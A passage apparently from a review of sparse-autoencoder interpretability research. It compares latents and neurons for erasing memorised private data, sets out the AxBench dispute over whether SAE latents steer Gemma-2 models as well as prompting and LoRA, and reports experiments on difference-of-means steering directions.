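A final experiment tested whether latents help erase information. The researchers trained the models on 1,500 invented phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, then tried to remove this data by setting MLP weights to zero. When latents guided the choice of weights, the models failed to give the private answer about 80% of the time, compared with about 65% when neurons guided it. For reworded questions, the figures were about 70% and 25%. The models still answered roughly 70% of unrelated questions correctly after the latent-guided edit, but about 20% after the neuron-guided one.

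The two edits differed in more than the basis. The neuron method deleted all of a neuron's outgoing weights, while the latent method deleted only selected ones. A neuron method that also deleted only selected weights might have done less damage to unrelated knowledge.

Chen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both tested Gemma-2 models, so the choice of model can't explain why latents did better than neurons in one study and matched them in the other. The findings are compatible, because a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour even if each neuron also responds to other things. A researcher who only needs to locate a behaviour could start with neurons, but one who needs to say what each unit means has more reason to train or download an SAE.

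### Steering and the AxBench dispute

In these experiments, researchers steer a model with an SAE by fixing one latent at a high value at every token so that a chosen concept appears in the text. Unlike the other interventions, steering is judged by the quality of the whole text rather than the probability of one answer.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared SAEs with other steering methods and concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, also did better than SAEs.

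The benchmark gives the model ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, and a language model rates the result 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a latent that produces fluent text without the concept scores no better than one that produces nonsense.

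In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result understates how well SAEs perform. They kept the scoring method but selected and used latents differently.

*AxBench* relied on labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents with automatically written descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had already tagged each post by topic. They looked for latents that were active on most posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and on few posts without it. They dropped rare tags and latents with little estimated influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

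They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, from values between 100 and 575, and measured performance on instructions they had not used to choose it. They say *AxBench* used one strength for all latents.

In Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums now steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. The same was true in a layer the researchers had not used to develop their method. SAEs still did worse than prompting, so the paper's subtitle, that they "can outperform simple baselines", is true for only some of the baselines.

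A difference in the model or the judge is unlikely to explain the improvement, because 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in *AxBench*. Latents chosen by the new method did better than random ones even with their old labels, so the choice of latent mattered as well as the label. Removing the filter for estimated influence made only a modest difference, and so did using SAEs with more active latents.

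Part of the improvement came from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the Neuronpedia ones, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than a typical automatic description. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone would not explain why the ratings for including the concept rose more for SAEs than for prompting, nearly closing the gap.

They also question the language model's reliability as a judge. They found that it gave a concept score of 0 to some texts that clearly included the requested concept. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, each such mistake makes the overall score 0 as well. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat more generous ratings than the language model, but the trial did not show a clear bias towards any method.

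Keeping only the best matches shows that some latents steer well, but a researcher who starts with a particular concept may find that the dictionary has no good latent for it. Prompting is usually better for someone who only wants the text, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "an exercise in controlled damage". They consider it useful for research, where a successful intervention confirms that a latent's label describes its effect as well as the texts on which it is active.

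Unlike SAEs, the new method also needs labelled examples, so it loses one of their main attractions. Someone who has those examples, for instance posts with and without the tag "baseball", can instead steer along the difference of class means.

### Small pushes along contrastive directions

Preliminary experiments by another group suggest that such difference-of-means directions affect a model at smaller magnitudes than latents do. They computed directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, using 30 matched prompts per side. They then gradually rotated the activation vector at a prompt's last token towards each direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. For comparison, they did the same with random directions and with the directions of ten latents highly active on the prompt.

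In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, small turns in random directions had little effect, as if later layers suppressed them. Turns along the contrastive directions had a strong effect at much smaller angles. In most cases, the dictionary latents behaved like random directions. The result was the same when the researchers let the vector's length change, and when they measured changes in output probabilities instead of activations.

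The researchers take this as evidence that SAE directions are not special to the model. But switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every word that could come next, while a single latent may represent something much narrower, so a smaller response to the latent is not surprising. A closer comparison would rotate the activation vector by the same angle towards a combination of latents that reconstructs the English-to-Mandarin difference.
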